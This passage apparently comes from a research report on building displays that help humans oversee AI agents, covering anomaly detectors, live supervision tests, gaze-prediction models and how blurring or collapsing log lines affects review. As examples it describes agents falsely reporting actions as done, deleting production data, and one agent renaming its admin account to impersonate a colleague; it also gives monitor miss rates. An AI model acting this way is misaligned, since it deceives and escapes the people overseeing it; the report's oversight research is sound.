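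The model's ability to locate the step also transfers badly to new kinds of work. A version trained without tasks in simulated physical environments distinguished good runs from bad ones there almost as well as the fully trained model, but it scored 38% at locating the step, compared with 53%. When an agent does unusual work, the marks are therefore likely to lose more accuracy than the warnings about whole runs.

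TrajAD's labels don't measure harm. Under them, an agent that cleans the same object twice is as anomalous as one that corrupts a database. Untrained models tended to overlook such repetition when the agent still reached its goal, and a reviewer short of time might prefer not to have it flagged. A detector trained on these labels can help estimate *p*, but the operator still needs another source for *h*.

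OpenClawBench better shows how a detector behaves when anomalies are less common, since only 14.8% of the runs in its test set were anomalous. GPT-5.4, used without special training, caught 81% of the anomalous runs but flagged 42% of all runs. A 12-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained on their labels also caught 81%, but flagged only 18% of all runs. This detector outputs one label for the whole run, so it can't mark a particular step. The labels it was trained on also record the step where the harm begins, and in a human audit, 97 of 103 recorded steps were within one step of the agreed answer. Someone could therefore use the same data to train a detector that locates steps.

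Even the trained detector would produce many false flags on single actions. Its results imply that it flagged about 7% of normal runs. If a detector with the same error rates judged each action in the 400-action log, it would raise about 29 false flags and have an 81% chance of flagging action 287. A flagged action would then have just under a 3% chance of being an anomaly. That chance may justify checking an action that deletes production data but not one that renames a variable, so the operator has to rank the flagged actions by how much harm they could do.

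A language model can also judge the steps directly, estimating likelihood and harm together. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HINTBench* on 596 runs, averaging 24 steps, from settings such as banking, travel booking and office work. They labelled 978 steps as risky, excluding ordinary bugs and counting only steps that could lead to something irreversible or otherwise serious. All the failures were the agents' own, with no attacker involved. Most of the runs were synthetic, made by inserting one to three failures into safe runs and keeping only those that all three annotators accepted. This probably makes the test easier than one using real logs.

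Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best judge of whole runs, caught 87.5% of the risky ones and cleared 76% of the safe ones. When asked to identify the risky steps, it found 59% of them, and 60% of the steps it named were correct. The scoring was lenient, since a named step counted as correct if it was within three steps of a risky one. In a 24-step run with one risky step, a random guess would be that close about 27% of the time. Letting the model reason for longer made almost no difference.

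A system's *marker recall* is the share of true anomalies that it marks. For a display that relies on such a judge, 59% is a reasonable first guess, though newer models may do better. The unmarked 41% could be a bigger problem than their share alone would indicate, because marks elsewhere may draw the reviewer away from them.

Three people who had trained on the labelling rules found 89% of the risky steps. The results for permission prompts were much worse, but these readers had an easier job. They knew which kinds of failure to look for, read whole runs, and found something wrong in three quarters of them. Problems were common enough that the readers were unlikely to lose focus.

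What the judges missed depended heavily on the kind of failure:

| Kind of failure | Example | Missed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Missed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Reporting a price of $90 when the tool returned $120 | 64% | 62% |
| Procedural | Making a requested transfer without confirming the recipient | 49% | 48% |
| Capability | Trying to edit a document with read-only access | 38% | 46% |
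| State | Reporting an email as sent after the sending failed | 31% | 43% |
| Goal | Booking a hotel when the user asked for a comparison | 25% | 28% |

Both judges missed about half of the procedural failures, a category that would include deleting a volume during an authorised cleanup without checking what it holds. They did best on actions that went beyond the user's request. This is a little surprising, because the automated checks that Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested often approved actions outside the permitted scope. The results probably differ because most of the rules in that study did not appear in the text, whereas a HINTBench judge can compare the booking with the request.

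Timing matters even more than the kind of failure. Wang and colleagues also cut off each risky run right after its first risky action, which is roughly what a live supervisor sees. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caught 40% of the risky runs instead of 87.5%, and GPT-5.5 caught 45%. Some of the drop must come from having fewer risky steps to find. But much of the evidence of a bad run, such as an error message or a wrong total, also comes later. A display for reading finished logs can show that evidence, but one for approving actions before they run cannot.

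Specialised safety classifiers did poorly in the same tests. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 10.5% of the risky runs, and a version of AgentDoG flagged 96% of the risky runs but also 93% of the safe ones. Each classifier ran with its standard instructions, so adapting the instructions might help. Better instructions helped the general models in OpenClawBench. On 300 runs labelled by humans, a guide to the five kinds of anomaly raised GPT-5.4's F1 score from 0.286 to 0.557. F1 combines missed anomalies and false alarms into one number from 0 to 1. Only 25 of the 300 runs were anomalous, and the annotators did not always agree on which, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, writing such a guide takes much less work than training a detector.

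### Whether stepping in at a flagged step helps

The value of a look assumes that catching an anomaly prevents its harm. ReplayRCA tests something close to this by rerunning failed tasks. The program restores the simulated shop to its state just before a chosen step, replaces the agent's action with another one and lets the agent continue alone. It does this five times. Agents sometimes succeed on a second try anyway, so the program also replays the original action five times as a placebo. The score, called *causal repair*, is

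success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action.

The placebo, restarting at a random step and changing nothing, led to success 28% of the time. In a naive test, all of these successes would have counted as the supervisor's.

Canale and Soulis gave 13 models the full records of 62 failed runs, told them that each run had failed and asked for one replacement action per run. The replacements raised the success rate by 32 to 51 percentage points, but the estimates were too uncertain to rank the models. Five runs still failed with every model's replacement, probably in part because some runs contain several independent mistakes.

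Choosing the step that others would choose is a different skill from choosing a useful correction. GPT-6 Astra picked the most popular step more often than any other model, on 87% of the failures, but came eighth in causal repair. In one run, the agent had to refund a customer for late deliveries and then send an email about it. Seven models rewrote the email at step 43, and all five continuations succeeded, compared with one in five for the original email. Another model changed the refund at step 42, and none of its continuations succeeded, compared with three in five when the agent's own refund was kept. HINTBench's scoring would count steps 42 and 43 as the same location. Five replays is a small sample, but a correction made one step away from the right place can make the outcome worse, even when a location test would accept it.

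Five models also supervised the agents live, without knowing how a run would end. They saw each irreversible action before it happened and could replace one action per run. Every supervisor stepped in on at least 59 of the 62 runs that were heading for failure, but success rose by only 31 to 46 points, so noticing trouble was apparently not the main difficulty. With GPT-6.1 Sol, success rose by 45 points when it diagnosed the failures afterwards but only 31 when it supervised live. It tended to step in early, and 81% of its interventions made the agent read a document or an order instead of correcting the pending action. The agent could then make the same mistake later.

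These results probably understate how well a human reviewer can prevent irreversible harm. ReplayRCA gives credit only if the agent completes the task, but a reviewer who blocks an agent from deleting a database has saved the database even if the task then fails. The results apply better to errors where the reviewer has to redirect the agent. An operator could account for this difference by multiplying *h* by the share of harm that intervening would prevent. That share should be close to 1 for blocking a deletion and might be between a third and a half for redirecting a confused agent. The second figure is a guess based on AI supervisors in one simulated shop.

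### Harm spread over several steps

Some harm comes only from a combination of actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. An administrator can have good reasons to rename an account, and a message asking where code is stored looks harmless, so scoring each action separately could easily give both a low risk score.

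The same can happen in the 400-action log. Suppose that at action 140 the agent labels the production volume "temporary" to get around a naming error, and that action 287 is a routine command to delete all temporary volumes. Scored alone, the relabelling might have a harm of 5 and the cleanup a harm of 20. Together they destroy the company's data, with a harm of 1,000. If H is the harm of a whole sequence of actions, the scorer should give action *n* the harm that it adds to what came before:

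h(n) = H(actions 1 to n) − H(actions 1 to n − 1).

The relabelling then still has a harm of 5, but the cleanup has a harm of 995. A scorer can only work this out if it connects two lines that are 147 actions apart, and the display has to show both. Most of the harm from disabling the test likewise comes from a later release that the test would have stopped.

Long gaps like this seem to be common. In 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, Wang and colleagues found that the error typically entered 18% of the way through and that the median gap before it surfaced was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in most of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. TrajAD's artificial errors are mostly in the middle of a run, so a detector trained on them may be weak at catching early errors like these.

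A judge that rereads the earlier record might therefore catch many of these failures. The researchers estimate that an independent judge could have caught 74% of them, but they didn't test one. That figure looks optimistic, because HINTBench's judges missed factual errors more than any other kind, including claims that contradicted what a tool returned. In the study of failed runs, a language model produced all the labels and no human checked them. The study is still decent evidence that errors travel a long way through a run, but it can't show how often they cause real damage, because none of the runs changed a shared or outside system.

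Scores for whole runs are useful here even though they don't show where the risk is. OpenClawBench's rule counts writes and errors across the run and adds points for two or more side effects, so many small risks can add up to a high score. If a run scores high but no single action stands out, the operator should not let the display fold most of it away, because the reviewer needs to see the sequence of actions and marking a single line can't replace that.

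## Predicting where a reviewer will look without help

Risk scores show the operator which actions deserve a look, but the reviewer would look at some of them anyway, and marking those gains little. Let *g* again be the chance that the reviewer looks at an action without help, and let *q* be the chance that a reviewer who looks at an anomaly understands it and objects. Without help, the reviewer catches the anomaly with probability *g* × *q*. If a mark guarantees a look, the probability rises to *q*. The gain in detection is therefore

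Δ = q × (1 − g).

If *q* = 0.136, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, marking an action with *g* = 0.05 adds 13 percentage points to the chance of catching it, while marking one with *g* = 0.9 adds just over one. The operator has to predict gaze to tell these cases apart, and the best-developed gaze-prediction programs work on photographs.

### The classic model

*A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) describes the model on which Itti later based the video compression method. The model processes a colour image in five steps.

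1. *Split the image into features.* The program separates brightness, colour and orientation. Brightness is the average of the red, green and blue values. Colour contrasts red with green and blue with yellow. For orientation, filters respond to edges at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees.
2. *Compare each point with its surroundings.* The program makes smaller and smaller copies of each channel, so that one pixel comes to represent a larger patch. It then subtracts a coarse copy from a fine one. The difference is large for a red word in a grey paragraph and close to zero for a red word in a red paragraph. Six pairs of sizes give 6 maps for brightness, 12 for colour and 24 for orientation.
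3. *Normalise.* The program rescales each of the 42 maps to the same range, from 0 to *M*. It then multiplies the map by (*M* − *m*)², where *m* is the average of all the peaks except the highest.
4. *Sum.* It adds up the maps for each feature, normalises the three results and averages them into one saliency map.
5. *Select and suppress.* The strongest point wins. The program then suppresses a disc around it for 500 to 900 milliseconds of simulated time, so that the next-strongest point can win.

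The normalisation step rewards whatever is unique. Let the range run from 0 to 10. One red line among grey ones might give a peak of 10 while the other peaks average 2, and the program multiplies that map by 64. If red lines are scattered all over the log, the other peaks might average 9, and the factor is 1. (Forty red lines in a single block are another matter, because in the coarser copies they can merge into one large patch.)

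The model reproduced some well-known results about human search. It selected an item with a unique colour or orientation first, however many other items there were. When only a combination of features distinguished the target, the model's search time grew with the number of items, as it does for people. Itti and colleagues had no objective standard for judging the model on photographs, but most of the places it selected were objects of interest such as faces, flags and vehicles.

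But like peripheral vision, the model can't distinguish a dangerous command from a harmless one. Its finest comparison uses a copy of the image at a quarter of the original size, which shrinks a letter ten pixels tall to two or three pixels, too small to read.

### Learned models and their scores

Later models learn from recorded gaze. They usually start with a neural network that already recognises objects or matches pictures to captions, then learn which of its features attract the eye. This lets them respond to faces, text and whole objects as well as to contrast. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge, 2025) introduced DeepGaze MSDB, which runs each image, at ten sizes, through two such networks. A much smaller network then turns the features into a map of how likely a fixation is to land on each pixel.

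Researchers commonly score such maps in three ways:

- The **area under the curve** (AUC) is the chance that a place where somebody looked has a higher predicted value than a place where nobody did. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.
- For **normalised scanpath saliency** (NSS), they rescale the map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then average its values at the places where people looked.
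- **Information gain** compares the model with a baseline that ignores the image. It is log₂(model's probability / baseline's probability), averaged over the fixations and expressed in bits.

Suppose a screen has ten equal horizontal bands, with an error message in the top one. The model gives that band a probability of 0.30, the two middle bands 0.14 each and the other seven 0.06 each. The baseline reflects only reviewers' habit of looking at the middle, so it gives the two middle bands 0.20 each and the others 0.075. If the reviewer looks at the error message, the model's AUC for that fixation is 1, because every other band has a lower value. Its NSS is (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.074, or 2.7. Its information gain is log₂(0.30 / 0.075), or 2 bits, because it gave the band four times the baseline's probability.

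Now the reviewer looks at one of the middle bands. The baseline contains no information about what is on the screen, yet its AUC for this fixation is 0.94, compared with 0.83 for the model. This is how *centre bias*, the tendency to look near the middle of a picture, inflates the score of any map with high values there. Information gain removes this advantage because the baseline's own gain is always zero.

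Centre bias has a large effect in practice. The MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark has a leaderboard for CAT2000, a dataset with 20 categories of images. On it, a map of centre bias alone has an AUC of 0.84, higher than a version of the Itti-Koch model (0.79) and several neural networks. On NSS, the centre map (2.09) nearly ties with DeepGaze IIE (2.11), a strong model from 2021.

Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. Log lines start at the left margin, and the newest may be at the bottom, so reviewers probably look at logs differently from how people look at photographs. An operator would have to measure where reviewers habitually look and use that as the baseline. Otherwise, a model could score well just by predicting that people look where the text is.

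The benchmark's best-known test is MIT300. *MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark* (Kümmerer, Bylinskii and colleagues) describes it as 300 indoor and outdoor scenes, viewed by 39 observers for three seconds each without a task. Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026), in *Raising the Ceiling*, report a current best result of 1.26 bits, from DeepGaze MSDB. This means the model gives the places where people looked roughly 2.4 times the probability that centre bias alone would. They also estimated a practical ceiling of 1.45 bits, based on how well other people's gaze predicts a new viewer's, so the model captures 87% of what can be predicted on this test.

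*DeepGaze3.5-VL* (Agrawal, Bethge and Kümmerer, 2026) trained a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to predict each fixation from the ones before it. On a related set of photographs, this newer model scored 2.18 bits, compared with 1.49 for an older model of the same kind. But its predictions require the viewer's earlier fixations, which an operator who lays out a log in advance doesn't have, so the 1.26 bits are a better guide to what a display could use.

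### How much carries over to a log

Saliency models lose much of their accuracy even between sets of photographs. Kümmerer and colleagues found that a model trained on one set lost more than 40% of its information gain on another. Training on four sets still left 58% of that gap. The remaining errors came largely from differences in centre bias and in the size of the things that drew people's eyes. Adjusting fewer than 20 settings to the new set closed about three quarters of the remaining gap, and about 50 images were nearly enough for this adjustment.

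A change in how researchers collect the data can hurt predictions even more. The appendix to *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* describes a test on SALICON, a dataset in which online workers moved a mouse instead of having their eyes tracked. With average settings, the model scored −0.03 bits, slightly worse than centre bias alone. After adjustment it scored 0.26, close to the 0.31 of a model trained on SALICON. An operator who ran an off-the-shelf gaze model on screenshots of a log could easily get predictions as poor as the unadjusted model's, and wouldn't find out without recorded gaze to check them against.

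*Raising the Ceiling* reports that DeepGaze MSDB favours visually prominent text, such as large or styled lettering, over text that matters for its meaning. In one image, people looked at an artist's name on a small ticket, but the model didn't predict this. On a log, this bias could cause two kinds of error. If the model underestimates *g* for a small but meaningful line, the display adds a mark that the reviewer didn't need. Overestimating *g* for a large heading or a coloured warning is much more dangerous, because the display then leaves a risky line unmarked on the assumption that the reviewer will see it.

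### What the reviewer is looking for

Meaning clearly matters for gaze, although its advantage over plain contrast depends on the pictures. On MIT1003, a set of 1,003 photographs, the Itti-Koch model has an AUC of 0.757 and DeepGaze MSDB has 0.905. This comparison isn't entirely fair, since the Itti-Koch model never learned from gaze and has no centre bias built in. *Understanding Low- and High-Level Contributions to Fixation Prediction* (2017) compares two more closely matched models, both learned. One uses only brightness, colour and local contrast, and the other uses features from object recognition. On CAT2000, the contrast model scored −0.02 bits and the object model 0.08, and neither improved much on centre bias.

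The image also becomes less useful for predicting fixations as viewing goes on. In the *DeepGaze3.5-VL* experiments, a version given the image but not the viewer's earlier fixations predicted the first fixations with about 2.7 bits of information gain and the 12th with about 0.25. A version given both stayed about equally accurate throughout.

The 12th fixation comes about three seconds into the review. A five-minute review has about 1,200 fixations, so a map based on the image alone would be informative for about 1% of them. The map may be informative again for the first 12 fixations on each new screen. At 50 lines per screen, the 400-action log fills eight screens, so those fixations would be 8% of the total. Where the reviewer looks the rest of the time depends on what they have already read and what they want to find out.

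The reviewer's task affects gaze from the first eye movement. Agrawal and colleagues also trained DeepGaze3.5-VL on people searching photographs for a named object, such as a clock. Information gain was 3.27 bits, compared with 2.15 bits when people viewed the same kind of photographs freely. Nearly all the advantage came from photographs that contained the object, where information gain was 4.23 bits. It was 2.29 bits when the object was missing, and people seemed to fall back on something like ordinary exploration.

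Reviewing an agent is more like the search where the object is missing. Most screens of the log contain no anomaly, and "anything dangerous" has no particular shape, so telling the model that the viewer is searching for danger would probably improve its predictions only a little. A narrower instruction might help more. Someone checking for deletions will read different lines from someone checking for leaked passwords, so the operator has to record gaze from people doing the actual review.

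### Reading prose, code and interfaces

A model of where people look in photographs doesn't account for how they read. Readers' eyes mostly move along the line and occasionally jump back. They often skip short, common or predictable words and rest longer on long or rare ones. When people skim, the layout guides their eyes towards headings and the beginnings of lines. Programmers read code less linearly than prose, jumping between where a name is used and where it is defined.

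These habits could work against a reviewer. The command `rm -rf`, which deletes files without asking, is short, and an engineer has seen it thousands of times. A harmless 40-character identifier on the next line may well get more attention because it is long and unfamiliar. This is an extrapolation from ordinary reading, and a skilled engineer may have learned to stop at `rm` because it is dangerous.

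Developers already apply saliency models to screens. *A Deep Learning Framework for Visual Attention Prediction and Analysis* (2025) divides news interfaces into a grid and ranks the segments by a score based on DeepGaze IIE's map. A grid would also suit logs, since an operator needs one value per line rather than one per pixel. However, the paper uses DeepGaze IIE because of its results on MIT300, a benchmark of photographs. Those results are weak evidence that the model can predict attention on a news page, and even weaker evidence that it can do so on a log. *Raising the Ceiling* notes that even radiology, pathology and driving have no model as effective as those for everyday scenes.

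### When the scene changes

A reviewer watching an agent live sees a moving display, and gaze is harder to predict on moving scenes than on still ones. On a set of 538 videos, *Raising the Ceiling* reports 1.91 bits for one of the best models and a ceiling of 3.05 bits, both measured against a map that treats every place as equally likely.

*Mind the Gap* (Ryu and Wallraven, 2026) compared how well drivers and vision-language models predict accidents. Thirty licensed drivers watched two-second clips from 100 dashcam videos, half of which ended in an accident, and said after each clip whether an accident was about to happen. The earliest clip began 6.5 seconds before the event, and the latest ended half a second before it. The drivers' F1 score rose from 0.46 on the earliest clips to 0.88 on the latest, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose only from 0.54 to 0.62. Four other models also improved much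 less than the drivers. The gap between people and models became significant for the clips that began 3.5 seconds before the event.

The drivers' gaze changed at about the same point. The similarity of different drivers' gaze shifted significantly between the clips that began 4.5 and 3.5 seconds before the event in the accident videos, but stayed stable in the safe videos. The change was small. The drivers also saw the clips in random order, so the study didn't record one person reacting to a developing danger.

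Ryu and Wallraven also compared the drivers' gaze with the parts of the image that most influenced the model InternVL-3. In selected examples, the two matched well while the drivers' priorities stayed the same and less well when the drivers turned to something new, such as an overpass or a road sign. InternVL-3 was predicting accidents rather than gaze, so this isn't a direct test of saliency models, and all five models date from 2025. The result is still a reason for caution with live logs, because a gaze prediction may be accurate while the agent does routine work and fail once something starts to go wrong, which is when the operator most needs it.

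Drawing the models' attention to the right places didn't solve the problem. When Ryu and Wallraven enhanced the parts of the video where people had looked, performance rose by about 4% for the open models and less than 1% for the commercial ones. Written hints, such as an instruction to watch the vehicle, raised performance by about 7%. The models apparently had trouble judging what they were shown, much like a reviewer who makes a decision miss by looking at action 287 and misjudging it.

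### The list of risky parts that people would pass over

To compare risk with gaze, the operator needs a value of *g* for each line. A gaze map gives the chance *p* that a single fixation lands on the line, found by adding up the probabilities of all the pixels in it. If the reviewer makes *n* fixations on that screen, and each is independent of the others, the chance of at least one look is

g = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

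A five-minute review of eight screens allows about 150 fixations per screen. On a screen of 50 lines, the average line has *p* = 0.02, which gives *g* = 0.95, while a line with *p* = 0.001 has *g* = 0.14. If the reviewer has only one minute, *n* falls to 30 and *g* for the average line drops to 0.45. These values are rough because real fixations aren't independent: people read in order and tend not to return at once to what they have just seen. But they show that time matters as much as appearance, and a saliency map doesn't show how long the reviewer will spend on a screen.

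The operator can then rank the lines by *r* × (1 − *g*). The risk scores and gaze values here are invented:

| Part of the log | Risk score *r* | Chance of a look *g* | r × (1 − g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 287, deleting the production volume | 50 | 0.05 | 47.5 |
| Push to a public repository | 15 | 0.40 | 9.0 |
| Deletion of production rows, with a red warning | 20 | 0.90 | 2.0 |
| Forty red lines from a failed test | 1 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

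The most useful part of this table is the top, which lists the few actions that are risky and easy to pass over. Deleting rows is riskier than the push but ranks below it, because the red warning should draw the reviewer's attention anyway. If that is wrong and *g* is really 0.3, the deletion's value is 14 and it should rank above the push. Gaze predictions for logs are too uncertain for a high *g* to justify leaving a very risky action unmarked. It is safer to mark everything above some risk score and use *g* only to decide how strong each mark should be, or to choose between actions of similar risk.

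Better values of *g* require eye tracking, because reviewers can't reliably report where they looked. Results on photographs suggest that a pilot could start with about 50 screens, though a log may need more because the model has to learn new habits and not just new settings. Datasets of photographs often have about 15 viewers per image. The operator should test each prediction on a reviewer whose gaze the model has not used, since *Raising the Ceiling* found that skipping this step overstated agreement between viewers by 0.30 to 0.35 bits. The eye tracker's precision is also a limit, because at 60 cm an error of half a degree puts the recorded gaze about 5 mm from its true position, possibly on the neighbouring line.

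The pilot has to measure several things that no model trained on photographs can predict. These include where reviewers habitually look on a log, regardless of what the lines contain, and how often they scroll past a screen without stopping, because a line on a skipped screen has a *g* of zero whatever it looks like. The pilot also has to show which commands experienced engineers stop at, which they skip, and whether they read differently once they suspect that something is wrong. To test for that change, the operator should put a harmless fake anomaly early in some of the recorded logs and compare how people read the lines after it with how they read the same lines in an ordinary log.

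## Choosing how much detail to remove from the rest of the display

The operator now has a short list of actions that the reviewer should see, and several hundred others that compete for the reviewer's gaze. Engineers can choose which parts of a foveated display stay sharp in two ways, but the one that works best for graphics is of little use for oversight.

### Following the eye or fixing the sharp parts in advance

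A *gaze-contingent* display tracks where the viewer is looking and keeps that spot sharp. *Foveated 3D Graphics* (Guenter, Finch and colleagues, 2012) describes one built for a desktop monitor. The program drew three layers around the point of gaze, each wider and coarser than the one inside it, and blended them into a single picture. This cut the number of pixels computed by a factor of 10 to 15. At the milder of two settings, viewers rated the foveated picture as equal to or better than the ordinary one.

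The viewer need not notice the missing detail, because the display removes only what their eyes couldn't have made out. But the display has to update quickly when the eyes move. In one experiment described below, the screen updated within 8 milliseconds of an eye movement, before people could see the old picture at the new point of gaze.

A system with *fixed* foveation selects the sharp parts in advance, as Itti's video compression did. The picture doesn't change when the viewer looks somewhere else, so anyone who looks at a part with reduced detail finds information missing. Better predictions of gaze make this rarer but can't prevent it.

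That is a drawback for graphics, but the invisible method has a worse one for oversight, because it changes nothing the reviewer sees. Every line of the log would look sharp whenever the reviewer looked at it, so action 287 would be as easy to pass over as before. A display can only change where people look by changing something they can see. The oversight display therefore needs sharp parts that are fixed in advance according to risk, and some reviewers will look at a reduced part and need the detail that was removed.

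### How fast sight falls off

The amount of detail that a gaze-contingent display can remove depends on how quickly sight worsens away from the point of gaze. The usual formula is a straight line:

ω(e) = m × e + ω₀

Here *e* is the distance from the point of gaze in degrees, and ω is the width of the narrowest pair of light and dark stripes that the viewer can still make out. At the point of gaze the width is ω₀, for which Guenter and colleagues used 1/48 of a degree, or 1.25 minutes of arc. Their tests with viewers put the slope *m* between 1.32 and 1.65 minutes of arc per degree. With the lower value, a pair of stripes 10 degrees away has to span at least

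1.32 × 10 + 1.25 = 14.45 minutes of arc.

On a screen 60 cm away, 10 degrees spans 10.6 cm and 14.45 minutes of arc spans 2.5 mm, the height of a lower-case letter. One pair of stripes per letter is far too coarse for a reader to tell an *e* from an *o*.

*Visual Acuity Consistent Foveated Rendering towards Retinal Resolution* (2025) still builds on the same linear formula. The survey *Foveated Rendering* (2022) calls it a good approximation within about 8 degrees of the centre of gaze, but it seems to stay accurate further out. The formula gives a width for a single stripe (half of a pair) of 2.3 minutes of arc at 2.5 degrees, 3.9 at 5 degrees and 10.5 at 15 degrees. All three are within 8% of the smallest gaps that the ten adults in the crowding study could see at those distances.

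### What concentration does to the periphery

The formula does not account for what the viewer is doing. *Towards Attention-aware Foveated Rendering* (Krajancich, Kellnhofer and Wetzstein, 2023) tested whether people see less in the periphery when a task at the centre demands their attention. Ten adults kept their eyes on a spot where letters appeared for half a second in total, and reported whether the letter T was red or green. At the same time, a faint striped patch appeared on each side, 7, 14 or 21 degrees away, and they also reported whether the two patches had the same orientation. The T appeared alone in the easy version and as one of four or six letters shown one after another in the harder versions.

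With the T alone, people needed about the same contrast at all three distances, because the researchers had enlarged the farther patches to make up for weaker sight. With four letters, they needed almost twice as much contrast at 7 degrees and over three times as much at 21. With six letters, they needed up to four times as much.

Thirty people then did the letter task in the middle of a photograph. The researchers foveated one half of the photograph and adjusted the blur until people could barely tell which half looked worse. The slope *m* that people tolerated was 0.0198 degrees per degree with one letter, 0.0420 with four and 0.0596 with six. The first slope equals 1.19 minutes of arc per degree, close to the result of Guenter and colleagues, and the last is three times as steep. At 10 degrees from the point of gaze, the finest stripes that the blur had to preserve grew from 13 minutes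 of arc per pair with one letter to 37 with six.

On the reviewer's screen, 37 minutes of arc is 6.5 mm, slightly more than the 6 mm between lines when a monitor 30 cm tall shows fifty lines of text. A reviewer puzzling over a difficult command might therefore not notice if the lines 10 cm away merged into an even grey. These sizes are rough because they come from photographs and depend on how the researchers modelled the blur, but the ratios between the slopes depend much less on the blur model. All participants did the easy version first and the hardest last, so tiredness may explain part of the increase. The effect was somewhat smaller on brighter screens.

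Krajancich and colleagues treat the lost sensitivity as useful, because a headset needn't draw what its wearer won't notice. But it is a problem for a supervisor who relies on peripheral vision to notice new warnings. They will be worst at noticing them while reading a hard command, which is what the display is designed to show them. A designer's glance at the screen is too easy a test of whether a dimmed line is visible enough, since a reviewer absorbed in a command might need up to four times the contrast to detect it. A live display should therefore not dim anything that the reviewer must notice in their peripheral vision, and it should repeat an important warning once they have finished with the current action.

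### Blur as a way to steer the eyes

Removing detail can also lead people to look elsewhere. In *Saliency-Aware Subtle Augmentation Improves Human Visual Search Performance in VR*, Lukashova-Sanz and Wahl (2021) had 20 people search panoramic photographs in a virtual-reality headset for a small striped cross. Each person did 216 trials of up to 20 seconds each. The researchers used a saliency model to pick out parts of each scene, and blurred those parts weakly, more strongly or not at all.

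| | No blur | Weaker blur | Stronger blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses missed | 17% | 11% | 10% |
| Average time to find a cross | 8.4 s | 8.1 s | 7.7 s |
| Fixations needed to find it | 11.9 | 10.8 | 9.6 |
| Fixations on the most salient 5% of the scene | 23% | 20% | 19% |

The weaker blur prevented nearly as many misses as the stronger one, so a display may not have to remove much detail to be useful. The weaker blur also shortened searches slightly, but that could be chance. People may have learned over the session that the cross was never in a blurred part, but the improvement already appeared in the first third of the trials.

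The cross was always in a low-saliency part of the scene, which the blur hardly touched. In the oversight display, this would be like having risk scores that are never wrong. The experiment had no trials with the cross in a heavily blurred part, which would correspond to a program mistaking action 287 for routine cleanup. The cross was also made of fine stripes, which may have stood out more once other fine detail was gone, so part of the benefit might disappear with a different target.

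Machner, Lencer and colleagues (2020), in *Unbalancing the Attentional Priority Map via Gaze-Contingent Displays Induces Neglect-Like Visual Exploration*, used a similar technique to imitate *hemispatial neglect*, a condition that can follow a stroke, usually in the right half of the brain, and makes patients lose awareness of things on their left. Twenty-eight healthy people looked at ten picture-book scenes full of objects, first freely for 20 seconds each and then while searching for a named object such as a die. One filter made the colours on the left of the scene weaker than those on the right. A second, gaze-contingent filter blurred everything to the left of where the person was looking.

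People looked to the right first in 31% of the free-viewing trials without the imbalance and in 62% with the strongest version of the filters. During the search, the share rose from 32% to 58%, so the imbalance still affected people when they had a goal. They also paid less attention to the far left. Of the free-viewing fixations near either edge of the screen, the share at the right edge rose from about 60% to 70%.

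Their average gaze position over a whole trial hardly shifted, though, while in patients it shifts by 5 to 15 degrees. Much of the effect came in the first five seconds, so a reviewer who spends minutes on a log may have time to make up for such a bias, but one who watches a nine-second deletion does not. The study measured gaze, not missed objects, so it can't show how much a reviewer would miss because of the bias.

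Machner and colleagues deliberately kept the filters weak, arguing that people would have noticed stronger ones, become curious and explored the masked side more. They base this on earlier work with patients and simulated blind areas, and did not test it in this experiment. If they are right, a very subtle reduction is a bad choice for oversight, because it steers reviewers without their knowledge. The display should make any reduction obvious.

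### Reducing text

Software usually reduces text by shrinking it, greying it, collapsing it under a label or replacing it with a summary. These methods differ in what a reviewer can still see when only glancing at the log.

| Method | What a reviewer can notice at a glance | Whether it can hide an anomaly altogether |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller type | The number, length and order of the actions | No, every word is still on the screen |
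| Greyed type | The same, but less easily from the corner of the eye | No, unless the grey is too faint to read |
| Collapsed steps | That there are steps, and whatever the label mentions | Yes, until somebody opens them |
| Summary | Whatever its writer chose to mention | Yes, and it can also be false |

Applying the blur experiments to text is an inference, and it is weaker for the last two methods than for the first two. Blur removes fine detail but leaves the layout, and small or grey type has roughly the same effect for somebody looking elsewhere. A viewer can still see something of a blurred object and can check it with one eye movement. Collapsing a step removes the words, and the reviewer sees nothing more until they open it. Reviewers may therefore neglect collapsed steps more than blurred ones, although an obvious fold might instead make them curious. There seems to be no published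 study of where people look on a collapsed agent log.

Small type saves a lot of space and only modestly reduces how much the reviewer can read in one fixation. Suppose that reading a letter requires seeing gaps a fifth of its height. By the formula above, a single letter 2.5 mm tall is then readable up to 3.5 cm from the point of gaze, and one half as tall is readable up to 1.3 cm. But the smaller letters are also half as wide, so a fixation still covers nearly three quarters as many of them along the line. If 380 of the 400 actions had half-height lines and the other 20 stayed at full size, the log would shrink from eight screens to just over four with no text removed. Type this small is tiring to read for long, but that matters less if the reviewer only has to scan it.

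When steps are collapsed, the reviewer sees only their label. "Cleanup, 12 steps" hides action 287 completely, while "Delete volume: production data" takes up about as much room and lets a reviewer who happens to see it stop the agent or ask a question. A label should therefore copy the command and its target from the log, and steps should not share a label if any of them changes something outside the agent.

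Users miss such details when they disappear. In a Hacker News thread about Claude Code, one user wrote that seeing which files the agent was reading had often helped them decide how to interrupt it. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (posting as bcherny) replied that users could still see full file paths in verbose mode, but that more of the other details now required a key press to view. A file path takes up little space and can be the first sign that an agent is working in the wrong folder.

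Collapsing entries also hides the directions an agent tried and abandoned. *Atlas* (2026), a study of how researchers make sense of long agent runs, points out that these directions leave no trace in the final output, so people have to search the intermediate entries for them. A failed attempt to open a password file would be one of those entries.

### What summaries leave out

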